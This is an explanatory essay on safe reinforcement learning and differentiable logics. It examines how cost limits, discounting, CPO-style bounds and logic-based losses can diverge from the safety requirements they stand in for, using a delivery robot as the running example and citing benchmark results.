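In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more of a numerical reward. The standard way to add a safety requirement is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). At each time step t the system is in a state s_t and incurs a cost c(s_t) that is never negative. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

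E[c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + …] ≤ d.

Here d is the cost limit, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. Setting γ to 1 makes all steps count equally.

Limiting average cost is popular because the constraint has the same structure as the reward. Wachi and colleagues point out that if reward and cost share a discount factor, a weighted sum of the two is itself a reward, which any ordinary learning algorithm can maximize.

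But developers often want something else, namely that the system never visits an unsafe state. If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the specification is

P(c(s_t) > 0 for some t) = 0.

### When the two constraints agree

The two constraints are equivalent if d is zero, because a sum of non-negative terms can average zero only if every term is zero with probability one. The equivalence holds for any positive discount factor, but not if some costs are negative.

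For a limit d between 0 and 1, an undiscounted constraint is at least as strict as requiring that at most a share d of episodes contain a violation, as it was for the delivery robot with d = 0.01. At d = 1, the constraint no longer limits the share of episodes with violations. A robot that spends exactly one time step in a crowd on every trip meets the limit, with an expected cost of 1, even though every trip contains a violation.

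Researchers usually set the limit at 25. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced this limit along with Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. (Other researchers now maintain it as Safety Gymnasium.) A robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 lets a robot be unsafe in 2.5 percent of steps on average. If a robot's average cost is exactly 25, its violation rate (the share of episodes with any unsafe step) can be anything from 2.5 percent, if it is unsafe throughout one episode in 40, to 100 percent, if it is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode.

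Safety Gym supplies the costs, and the system's designer chooses the limit. Ray and colleagues did not offer the limit of 25 as a safety standard.

### Discounting

Ray and colleagues limit the undiscounted total cost, but the theory behind many algorithms applies to the discounted total, which can give little weight to late violations. At γ = 0.99, a certain violation at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, to the expected discounted cost. A robot that enters a crowd at that step on every trip would satisfy a limit of 0.01.

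With a limit of 25 on discounted cost, a robot could act safely for 138 steps and unsafely for the remaining 862 and still meet the limit, because its discounted cost would be just under 25.

A small enough limit d still gives a guarantee. In an episode of 1,000 steps, numbered from 0, a violation adds at least 0.99⁹⁹⁹ to the discounted cost, so the violation rate is at most d/0.99⁹⁹⁹. To keep that rate below 5 percent, the developers would need to set d to about two millionths. A limit small enough to control late violations is therefore much too strict about early ones, since it would rule out a policy with a three-in-a-million chance of a violation at the first step.

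### The second substitution in CPO

An algorithm also has to estimate how a change to the policy would affect the expected cost, because running every candidate policy would take too long. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) replaces the expected cost with a local estimate that uses only data from the current policy. Its algorithm, CPO, thus uses a surrogate for a constraint that may itself be a surrogate for the safety specification.

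For each state that the current policy visits, the estimate measures how much cost would change if the new policy chose one action there and the current policy chose every action after it. It adds up these separate effects, so it leaves out how several changes interact.

Suppose the delivery robot turns into the market street with probability 0.1 and, once there, drives into the crowd with probability 0.1, so it enters the crowd on 1 percent of trips. If an update raises both probabilities to 0.2, the true rate becomes 4 percent. The local estimate is 3 percent, because it starts from the original 1 percent and adds the effect of each change made on its own, which is one percentage point. If the update raises both probabilities to 0.5, the true rate is 25 percent but the local estimate is only 9 percent.

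CPO therefore keeps each update small. It limits the average KL divergence between the new and current policies, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, to a value δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected discounted cost is then at most

d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

The number ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from following the new policy for one step and then the current policy. The proof is sound. The excess does not build up over successive updates because each update starts from the current policy's actual cost.

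Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, which makes the bound d + 5,629ε. But the cost in most of their tasks is at most 1 per step, so no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ), which is 200. With their usual limit of d = 10, the bound improves on this maximum only if ε is below about 0.034. If the new policy's next action adds one expected violation in a single state, ε is 1 and the bound is 5,639.

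Much of the slack comes from one step of the proof, which bounds how far the distribution of visited states can shift. The proof measures this shift with a distance that can never exceed 1, but with these settings its bound on that distance is 14. Using 1 instead lowers the bound on the excess to 400ε, which is still too large to be informative when ε is 1. For the original bound to keep the excess below 1 at that ε, δ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 30 million times smaller than the one used. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO, notes that its own bound also loosens as γ approaches 1, and that neither bound accounts for errors in estimating costs from sampled episodes.

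The bound explains why small updates help, but only experiments can show whether CPO respects a limit, and their results disagree. Achiam and colleagues used CPO to train a simulated point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and the cost stayed close to the limit throughout training. In most tasks they added a safety margin by raising each state's cost according to a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This removed most of the remaining cost above the limit.

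Ray and colleagues tested CPO without the learned estimate on 18 harder tasks, with three runs each. CPO exceeded the cost limit on almost all of them, and its excess cost averaged 59 percent of an unconstrained algorithm's. For two methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, the excess was about 2 and 3 percent of the unconstrained algorithm's, but they obtained less than half of CPO's reward. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors.

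### Training with a limit of zero

If a limit of zero is equivalent to "never", developers could set d = 0. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (*SB-TRPO*, 2025) tried this with ten existing algorithms and one of their own. They trained each on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, five times per task from different random starting points. They report the *safety probability* (the share of episodes without a violation) and the *safe reward* (the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero).

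The SB-TRPO algorithm calculates the greatest cost reduction that a small update could achieve and requires 75 percent of it, which leaves some freedom to increase the reward. The table lists the safety probability, then the safe reward.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | Safest of all eleven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.99, 7.5 | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Point Push | 0.79, 0.33 | 0.77, −1.2 | 0.84, −0.48 |
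| Car Push | 0.71, 0.38 | 0.93, −1.3 | 0.93, −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 0.68, 1.6 | 0.86, −1.3 | 0.88, −2.2 |
| Car Goal | 0.66, 1.4 | 0.82, −0.73 | 0.89, −1.9 |
| Hopper Velocity | 1.0, 860 | 1.0, 880 | 1.0 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.98, 48 | 0.99, −3.8 | 0.99, −3.8 |

No method came close to perfect safety on the four push and goal tasks. The safest methods still had a violation in 7 to 16 percent of episodes, and they all had negative rewards, which a robot can get by moving away from its goal. The constraint was equivalent to the specification, but the trained robots satisfied neither. Wagner and colleagues attribute this training gap partly to noisy gradient estimates and partly to sparse costs, since a robot that narrowly misses a hazard incurs no cost and learns nothing from the near miss.

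CPO's reward is low specifically because it switches to a recovery step when no policy within reach of a small update meets the limit. This step reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. With a limit of zero, this happens most of the time. Wagner and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a two-step example, adapted here to the delivery robot. A shortcut leads past a crowd, and an untrained robot that takes it sometimes drives into the crowd. The best policy takes the shortcut and passes the crowd safely. But the recovery step reduces cost both by making the robot pass more safely and by making it take the shortcut less often. CPO never raises the probability of the shortcut again, because doing so would always add a little risk. If the robot took the shortcut on half of its trips before training, it will take it on at most half afterward.

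A Lagrange multiplier should fall when the policy's cost is below the limit. If the limit is zero, this can't happen because cost is never negative, so the multiplier can only rise or stay the same. The result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

SB-TRPO avoids both problems and has the best balance of safety and reward on most tasks. However, its average cost on the two goal tasks was 18, above even a limit of 15. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealized version reaches zero cost if a zero-cost policy exists, but the proof requires exact updates and a finite number of states.

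They also argue that a positive cost limit confuses the safety specification with a setting of the algorithm. The 75 percent in SB-TRPO is also such a setting. In a variant that estimates future rewards and costs with additional networks, increasing it from 75 to 80 percent raised the safety probability on Car Goal from 0.40 to 0.62 and cut the safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. In theory the setting does not affect the final cost, but in practice it works much like a cost limit.

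### Raising the limit to 15

Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the existing algorithms on four tasks with an average cost limit of 15. On Swimmer Velocity, where the robot must stay below a certain speed, the safety probability of all four fell below 1 percent, including CPO's, which had been 99 percent. One would expect this when the average limit is far above 1, since a robot can break the speed limit in every episode and still stay within the cost limit.

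On Car Circle, where the robot earns reward by driving in a wide circle but must stay within a narrower strip, the higher limit reduced CPO's safety probability from 0.99 to 0.54 and that of C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, from 0.97 to 0.69. Wagner and colleagues write that the algorithms became less safe on the easier tasks without much gain in reward. This is true of the other two algorithms, but CPO's safe reward on Car Circle rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11. These gains may or may not justify the loss of safety.

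The harder tasks also showed a trade-off between safety and reward. On Point Goal, RCPO, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, went from a safety probability of 0.85 and no reward to 0.71 and a safe reward of 1.0. SB-TRPO's results on that task, 0.68 and 1.6, are not clearly better given the variation between runs. Only one positive limit was tested, so another, such as 5, might give a better compromise.

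How strict a given limit is also depends on the task. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning requires an average cost of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks but well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks. A limit of 15 is therefore demanding on those navigation tasks but barely constrains the velocity and circle tasks.

Safe reward is an imperfect measure because it counts an episode with a violation as zero, so a robot with negative rewards can improve its score by being unsafe. CPO's safe reward on Swimmer Velocity rose from −3.8 to about zero when the limit was raised because nearly every episode now contained a violation.

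### Limits at each step

One alternative is to limit the expected cost of each step instead of the total. This is easy to enforce because the algorithm can rule out individual actions. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that such step-wise surrogates keep the policy safe during training but are conservative. Suppose a trip takes 100 steps and the total limit is 0.01, so each step may have an expected cost of 0.0001. If a robot has to cross one busy street at an expected cost of 0.005, that cost is only half the total limit but 50 times the limit for a single step.

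Chow and colleagues instead use a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state x an allowance L(x) for the rest of the trip. The allowance at the start must be at most d. In every state, the policy must satisfy

c(x) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(x).

The cost of the current step plus the expected allowance at the next step may not exceed the current allowance. Adding up these conditions over a whole trip shows that the expected total cost is at most the starting allowance L, and therefore at most the limit d. Each condition involves only one state and is linear in the action probabilities, so it is much easier to enforce than a limit on the total.

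To construct L, the developers need a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Suppose the baseline's only risk is 0.004, at the busy street. The developers can spread the unused 0.006 over the 100 steps, at 0.00006 each. L is then the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.00006 for every remaining step. At the street, the new policy may take a risk of 0.00406, so it still can't use the crossing with a risk of 0.005, although that crossing would satisfy the total limit. Repeating the construction with each new policy as the baseline can gradually relax this restriction. Chow and colleagues prove that L allows the best policy if the baseline is close enough to that policy, but concede that this condition is hard to check.

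A smaller cost limit d gives a stronger guarantee. With d = 0.01, a Lyapunov function permits the same average number of violations as an ordinary CMDP. With d = 0, it guarantees no violations but requires a baseline that never violates the specification. If the baseline is "stop and wait", the robot may go anywhere from which stopping is certain to keep it out of crowds. For large problems, a neural network has to estimate the Lyapunov function L, and its errors weaken the guarantee.

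### Limits in every state

An average over trips gives little weight to rare situations. If the robot meets a parade on only one trip in 2,000 and drives into it every time, for a single step, this adds 0.0005 to the average cost, a twentieth of the limit of 0.01. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting the expected future cost from every state and action that the policy can reach. The robot would violate this constraint, because its expected future cost is 1 once a parade comes into view.

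Limiting expected future cost is less strict than forbidding risky states outright. Zhou and colleagues describe two vehicles that meet at a narrow corridor. A ban on risky states would keep a vehicle from ever entering, while the cost limit lets it learn to negotiate its way through.

Setting a separate limit for every state would ordinarily require a separate Lagrange multiplier for each one. Zhou and colleagues approximate these multipliers with a formula that gives the reward less weight where the estimated risk is high. In a simulated ant task with moving obstacles, collisions fell by 33 percent, and in a driving simulator, violations fell by at least half, with little loss of reward. Some collisions and violations remained. The training updates are still averages over the states that the policy visits, so a situation that occurs on one trip in 2,000 leads to few corrections.

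A *feasibility function* identifies the states from which a policy will never violate the specification. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses one version, the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. This value is zero exactly when a violation never happens, so one condition on it replaces a separate condition for every future step.

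A learned estimate is almost never exactly zero, so Yang and colleagues treat a state as safe if its estimate is at most 0.1. This brings back the problem with discounting, because at γ = 0.99 a state that is certain to lead to a violation 230 steps later has a value of 0.099 and counts as safe. Yang and colleagues note that the approximation is valid only if violations from unsafe states come within a bounded number of steps.

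Yang and colleagues also identify what they call the safety paradox. Because an algorithm learns from violations, a safer policy gives it less data about the dangers that remain. They prove that an upper bound on the relative error of the estimated feasibility function grows as the policy becomes safer. The growth of this bound overstates the problem, because part of the bound does not shrink as the algorithm samples more episodes, while the actual error of the simple average they analyze does. But the difficulty is real, and it resembles the difficulty of measuring rare violations.

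To remedy this, they train a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the first. The second policy collects half of the data whenever more than 95 percent of states appear safe, and the algorithm reweights this data to correct for the difference between the policies. They report the fewest violations among the methods they compared on Safety Gymnasium, with competitive rewards. The approach needs a simulator or another setting where deliberate violations do no harm.

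### Limits on probability

If the town accepts violations on 1 percent of trips, the developers could constrain that probability directly. Wachi and colleagues describe this as quite challenging. Some researchers assume that the system follows known linear equations, and others use the conservative limit on the average number of violations instead.

If the cost is yes-or-no, developers can assign a cost of 1 to the first violation of a trip and 0 to later ones, and add a marker to the state that records whether a violation has happened. The undiscounted expected cost then equals the violation rate exactly, and a standard CMDP algorithm can limit it to 0.01. The usual constraint is therefore loose more because of its cost function and limit than because of the CMDP. But the new cost function gives a robot no incentive to leave a crowd once it has entered, and it makes an already sparse cost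 even sparser.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* applies to costs of any size and limits a combination of their mean and variance. It uses Cantelli's inequality, under which the probability that a cost exceeds its mean μ by at least λ is at most σ²/(σ² + λ²), where σ² is the variance. A robot that spends 54 seconds in crowds on every trip has zero variance, so the bound on its probability of exceeding one minute is correctly zero. For the robot that gets stuck for ten minutes on one trip in 100, the cost in minutes has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99, so the bound on the violation rate is 55 percent, although the true rate is 1 percent.

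### Costs that accumulate

Some costs matter only on average. Wagner and colleagues argue against average limits for collisions but accept them for wear and resource use. A fleet's electricity bill depends on the total over all trips, so cheaper trips can make up for an expensive one. The same is true of tire wear, and of minor nuisances such as noise if the town cares only about the total amount. Over 100,000 trips, the total will usually be close to 100,000 times the mean, so limiting the mean practically limits the total. A discount factor would distort the total by giving later steps less weight, even though a tire wears as much at step 500 as at step 1.

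Average limits also have an advantage over the simpler method of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. A limit is in the same units as the cost, so developers can choose it before training. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty. When Achiam and colleagues trained the ant to run in a circle, it incurred enormous costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5. Ray and colleagues add that a separate cost for hitting people still applies when the robot's task changes, whereas a reward that combines the task and the cost has to be redesigned.

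However, it matters whether a cost accumulates across trips or only within one. Wagner and colleagues give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. Suppose nine trips each use 60 percent of a full charge and the tenth needs 160 percent. The average is 70 percent, but the robot is stranded on the tenth trip because it cannot use charge left over from the others. Limiting the average is enough to control the electricity bill, but keeping the robot from running out of charge requires one of the stricter constraints that Wachi and colleagues list, under which the total cost of each trip stays within the limit with probability one.

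## Can a logical requirement become a loss or a reward without changing its meaning?

Each constraint so far limits a single quantity, such as time spent in crowds. Many safety requirements combine several conditions with words like "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". For example, a robot must always keep three meters from crowds or slow to walking pace, and it must eventually return to its depot. Formal logic gives such a requirement an exact meaning, which makes it a good specification. To train a system on the requirement, developers have to translate it into a number. The number is a loss for a network that answers one input at a time, and usually a reward for a system that acts over many time steps.

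### Turning a formula into a loss

A *differentiable logic* is a set of rules for translating a logical requirement into a loss or a reward. The rules assign a number to each basic comparison and an arithmetic operation to each connective, such as "and" or "or". For example, a robot might have to stay at least 3 meters from a crowd and drive at no more than 1 meter per second. If it is 2.5 meters away and driving at 1.2 meters per second, it misses the distance limit by 0.5 meters and the speed limit by 0.2 meters per second.

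Engineers who specify behavior over time often use *signal temporal logic* (STL), which has a score called robustness. The score of a comparison is the margin by which it holds, here −0.5 and −0.2. "And" takes the minimum of its parts, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over time steps, and "eventually" takes the maximum. The whole formula is satisfied if the final score is positive and violated if it is negative. Sources differ only on a score of exactly zero. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, count it as a pass, while *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) counts it as a failure.

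In this translation, only the sign of the score preserves the formula's meaning. The size of the score depends on the units. If speed were measured in kilometers per hour, the robot's excess speed would be 0.72 instead of 0.2, and speeding would count as the worse of its two failures.

DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), which Fischer and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures only shortfalls. It turns the comparison a ≤ b into max(a − b, 0), "and" into a sum, and "or" into a product, so the result is zero exactly when the formula holds. Fuzzy logics instead give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In the table, the degree for each of the robot's conditions is 1 minus the shortfall, which gives 0.5 and 0.8.

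| Logic | Value if the formula holds | "Keeps away and drives slowly" | "Keeps away or drives slowly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 0 or more | minimum: −0.5 | maximum: −0.2 |
| DL2 | exactly 0 | sum: 0.7 | product: 0.1 |
| Gödel (fuzzy) | 1 | minimum: 0.5 | maximum: 0.8 |
| Product (fuzzy) | 1 | a × b: 0.4 | a + b − ab: 0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz (fuzzy) | 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0): 0.3 | min(a + b, 1): 1 |

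The Łukasiewicz "or" is a permissive surrogate because it returns full truth even though the robot meets neither limit. The other rows give the correct result for both formulas. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) defined all these logics in a single framework in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In doing so, they found and fixed errors in earlier work.

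### Why the exact translations train poorly

The minimum passes a gradient only to the lowest score. While the robot's distance score is −0.5 and its speed score is −0.2, slowing down does not change the minimum, so training does not reward it. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. It is worst when several conditions are equally bad, because the minimum then rises only if all of them improve at once.

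They define a *shadow-lifting* "and" to avoid this. When all the scores are equal and not zero, a small increase in any one of them must raise the result. Two other properties would be desirable. An *idempotent* "and" gives the same result if a developer writes a condition twice, and an *associative* one gives the same result wherever the developer puts the brackets.

Varnai and Dimarogonas show that no "and" can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting at once. Take the score lists (1, 1, 1.01) and (1, 1.01, 1.01). Associativity lets us combine the equal scores first, and idempotence then reduces both lists to (1, 1.01), so they must get the same result. But the second list has made more progress from (1, 1, 1), so its result should be higher under a shadow-lifting "and".

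The same paper also shows that no "and" can be idempotent, smooth everywhere, and correct in sign. If one condition is exactly at its limit and the other has room to spare, the result must be zero, because the slightest worsening of the first condition makes the formula false. So at the point where both conditions are at their limits, improving either one alone leaves the result at zero. A smooth function that has no slope in either of those directions also has no slope when both scores rise together, but idempotence requires that two scores of 0.01 give 0.01. Giving up idempotence does not help training, because any smooth "and" with the correct sign still has a gradient of zero at that point.

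Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity. Their "and" is a weighted average that has the correct sign and leans toward the worst score. Raising one score can lower the result, which they prove is unavoidable given the other properties they want. With the setting from their simulations, scores of −1 and −0.5 combine to about −0.93. If the second score rises to 0, so that the second condition holds, the result falls to −0.97. Training would thus discourage the robot from meeting the second condition until it has dealt with the first.

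They tested this operator on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two places, with 25 runs per setting. Among successful runs, it satisfied the task 20 to 25 percent faster than the plain minimum did. However, without an initial hint about which way to go, the minimum led to a physically feasible solution in 84 percent of runs and the new operator in only 60 percent. With even a weak hint, both always succeeded.

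### A smooth "and" and "or"

Another option is to keep associativity and give up idempotence. *Prescribed Performance Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) had already replaced the minimum with a smooth function called log-sum-exp. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, build a whole logic, QLL, around it. In QLL lower values are better, and a comparison holds at values of 0 or below. The connectives are

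a and b: (1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

a or b: −(1/p) ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).

The number p, called the hardness, controls how closely the smooth "and" and "or" follow the exact maximum and minimum. The sum inside the first logarithm is larger than its larger term and at most twice that term, so the smooth "and" exceeds the maximum of a and b by at most (ln 2)/p. Similarly, the smooth "or" lies below the minimum by at most (ln 2)/p.

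At p = 5, this error can reach 0.14. The smooth "and" is a conservative surrogate because it can indicate a violation when both conditions hold. For example, two conditions with values of −0.1 each give +0.04. The smooth "or" is permissive because it can indicate success when both conditions fail, as when two values of +0.1 give −0.04.

A formula with both connectives can err in either direction. For example, suppose the formula is "(A and B) or C" and p = 5. If A and B are both at −0.05 and C is at 1, the formula holds, but its smooth value is about +0.09. If A is at −1 and both B and C are at +0.05, the formula fails, but its smooth value is about −0.09. The error of a single connective with n parts can reach (ln n)/p, and errors in nested connectives can add up. For any formula, developers can calculate the largest possible error and require a value that far below zero, which makes the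 surrogate conservative again.

Increasing p shrinks the error but also weakens the gradient. With p = 5 and shortfalls of 0.5 and 0.2, the "and" sends 82 percent of the gradient to the larger shortfall and 18 percent to the smaller one. The smaller share is never zero, so the connective is shadow-lifting. But when two values differ by 4, the smaller share is about two billionths of the gradient, which in practice is no better than the plain maximum.

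### What attacks missed

Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with each logic, five times per setting. In one test, the specification required the correct digit to keep the highest score when an attacker changes every pixel of a handwritten digit by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each logic, they used adversarial training, in which a gradient-based attack searched for the change with the highest constraint loss.

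They checked the trained networks with an attack, which searches for a violation but may miss one that exists, and with the verifier Marabou, which tries to determine whether any violation exists. Marabou had 30 seconds per case. The table gives the percentage of images that passed, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Training | Own attack found nothing | QLL attack found nothing | Verified | Undecided |
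|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four fuzzy logics | 92.3 to 94.7 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| STL (Varnai and Dimarogonas's version) | 68.5 ± 34.9 | 8.2 ± 3.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 ± 6.2 |
| DL2 | 70.4 ± 34.0 | 23.1 ± 20.3 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 67.7 ± 4.0 | 67.8 ± 4.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |

The networks trained with fuzzy logics looked the safest when each was attacked using its own training loss, but the verifier could not confirm that the requirement held for any of the images. These attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so where the loss is flat, they fail and the network appears safe. An attack using the QLL loss succeeded on more than 99 percent of the same images. Testing a system with its own training surrogate can therefore hide the surrogate's faults.

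QLL's lead over DL2 is large, but the spreads are also large. Even if the verifier had confirmed every undecided image for DL2, its average would have been about 37 percent, still below QLL's 46 percent.

However, the lead is weaker evidence about logic than it seems. For an image whose correct digit is c, the smooth formula becomes (1/p) ln Σ exp(p(yᵢ − y_c)), where yᵢ is the network's score for digit i. At p = 1 this is exactly cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. At p = 5 it is cross-entropy with every score multiplied by five and the result divided by five. So on this specification, training with QLL is essentially ordinary adversarial training. The experiment did not include adversarial training with cross-entropy as a baseline, so it cannot show that QLL improves on the standard method.

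The same formula also shows how far a useful surrogate can depart from its specification. The sum includes a comparison of the correct digit's score with itself, which adds exp(0) = 1, so the loss is always above zero. No network would pass if developers required a loss of zero or less, but the loss still works for training because the optimizer only has to lower it.

### What made the difference

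Flinkow and colleagues' full results contradict their claim that networks trained with QLL satisfied every tested constraint at substantially higher rates than those trained with any other logic. One specification requires only that the correct class score above a fixed threshold. Because it has no "and" or "or", STL and QLL produce the same loss, and both reached a verified rate of 93.4 percent on handwritten digits and 99.0 percent on pictures of clothing. DL2 reached only 24.2 and 15.2 percent.

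This formula has no connectives, so they cannot explain DL2's result. The likely cause is that DL2's loss is zero and flat as soon as the comparison holds. Training then stops improving a network that barely meets the threshold, and the attack has no gradient to follow toward nearby violations. STL and QLL keep rewarding a larger margin after the comparison holds. DL2 therefore represents the specification more exactly but produces a less robust network.

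On another task, a classifier had to recognize which faces of a die were visible and never report two opposite faces together. The best versions of QLL and STL had nearly equal verified rates, 82.9 and 82.4 percent. Networks trained with the Gödel and Łukasiewicz logics had exactly the same accuracy and verified rates as networks trained without a constraint, probably because the constraint loss gave them no useful gradient. In Gödel logic, for instance, "not" turns a truth value of 0 into 1 and every other value into 0, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

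The clearest advantage for QLL came from a specification about clothing and footwear. If a picture shows a garment, its correct class must outscore every type of shoe, and vice versa. The softest version of QLL, with p = 1, had a verified rate of 97.4 percent, compared with 31.0 for DL2 and at most 28.4 for STL. It lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. At p = 5 and p = 10, where the smooth "and" is closer to the exact one, the verified rates were 87.2 and 88.0 percent.

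The spreads are wide enough that p may not matter much here, but there is no sign in the results that a more faithful "and" helps. At p = 1, the connective can overstate a garment's loss by up to ln 3 (about 1.1), because the garment is compared with three kinds of shoes. Such a conservative surrogate pushes the network to leave a margin, which helps when an attacker can alter the image.

### What the adequacy theorem covers

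In a companion paper, *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) aim to justify such losses in theory. They object that DL2's guarantee applies only when the loss is exactly zero, and they are right that it does not explain what other values mean. A loss of 0.01 could come from one shortfall of 0.01, or from two shortfalls of 0.1 joined by "or". They also say that the loss is never exactly zero in practice, which is too strong, since a comparison that holds with room to spare has a DL2 loss of exactly zero.

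They propose treating satisfaction as a matter of degree. They define the degree as e^(−loss), so lowering the loss always raises it. They also prove that, for every p, this degree equals the degree to which the rules of QLL can prove the formula, so every value of the loss has a logical interpretation.

Even with the theorem, the smooth formula can disagree with a yes-or-no specification. With the exact maximum and minimum, a formula holds when its degree is at least 1. At p = 5, the two conditions that each held by 0.1 fall below that threshold under "and", with a joint degree of 0.96, and the two that each failed by 0.1 exceed it under "or", with a degree of 1.04. Capucci and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no verdict is the wrong standard for learned systems, because it can give opposite verdicts to two networks that behave almost identically. Their argument supports measuring degrees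 of violation during training, but it doesn't help a town decide whether a particular robot may enter service.

The theorem also covers only one input at a time. A requirement that holds "for every image within 0.2 of this one" ranges over infinitely many inputs, and the current theory has no connective to express it. Training uses an adversarial attack to search for the worst input, but the attack can miss it. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proven bound linking the loss to satisfaction of the exact specification. The (ln 2)/p calculation gives such a bound for a single input. For a whole region, developers would also need a sound bound on the loss at the worst input.

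### Requirements without a time limit

Many requirements for systems that act over time have no fixed end time. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) expresses them as formulas, which apply operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step" to facts that are true or false at each step. A learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it holds. PAC learning requires an algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The number of samples it needs may depend on the accuracy, the confidence, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the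 unknown probabilities of the environment.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows why. Adapted to the delivery robot, the example has two parking spots and the requirement "always stay parked". At one spot the robot never rolls away, but at the other it rolls into the road with a tiny probability p at each step. The developers know neither p nor which spot is which. Parking forever at the good spot satisfies the requirement with probability one, while trying to do so at the bad spot satisfies it with probability zero, because a robot that faces the same risk at every step is certain to roll away eventually.

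Until the robot rolls away, the algorithm can only guess. For a 95 percent chance of choosing correctly, it needs at least ln(0.1)/ln(1 − p) samples. That is about 230,000 if p is one in 100,000, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Whatever number of samples the developers choose in advance, it will be too few if p is small enough.

The problem disappears if the requirement is to stay parked for 1,000 steps. With p at one in 100,000, the bad spot then fails only 1 percent of the time, so either choice is within 5 percentage points of the best. Over so few steps, a p too small to detect would also cause too few failures to matter. But a long time limit still requires a lot of data. Over ten million steps, a p of about five in a billion causes a 5 percent failure rate, and ruling that out would take about 450 million samples.

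Yang, Littman and Carbin also tested existing algorithms and found that they needed more and more samples as the critical probability shrank. The researchers describe several ways around the theorem. Developers can set a time limit, or accept an algorithm that reports how close to optimal its policy is, although the answer may be "anywhere from perfect to useless". They can also use knowledge about the environment. For example, if they know that every possible event has a probability of at least 0.001, they can be 95 percent sure that a spot is safe after about 3,000 uneventful steps there. The remaining option is to change the logic.

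### Discounting changes the requirement

Alur and colleagues study a version of LTL that gives later events less weight. "Eventually p" has the value λⁿ, where n is the first step at which p is true and λ is a discount factor below 1. "Always p" has the value 1 − λⁿ, where n is the first step at which p is false, or 1 if p never fails. "And" takes the minimum of its parts' values. They show that a PAC algorithm exists for this logic. At λ = 0.99, a robot that must always stay off the road but rolls into it at step 500 scores 0.993. A small risk therefore hardly affects the score, and the algorithm doesn't need to detect it.

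Discounting makes the problem learnable by changing what counts as good behavior. Suppose a robot must "eventually deliver the parcel and always avoid crowds". A safe detour takes 300 steps, and the direct route takes ten but goes through a crowd. Ordinary LTL gives the detour a value of 1 and the direct route a value of 0. With λ = 0.99, the detour scores 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, because the delivery comes so late. A robot that waits before taking the direct route, enters the crowd at step 65 and delivers at step 75 scores higher, at about 0.47, even though it breaks the safety condition.

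The detour scores higher only if λ is above about 0.998. To choose λ safely, developers would need to know how long a safe route takes, and they may have to learn this by training. Discounting can even give a positive value to a contradiction. Alur and colleagues consider the formula "always p, and eventually not p". At λ = 0.99, the best policy keeps p true for 69 steps, then makes it false, and scores about one half.

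### Average reward keeps the best policies

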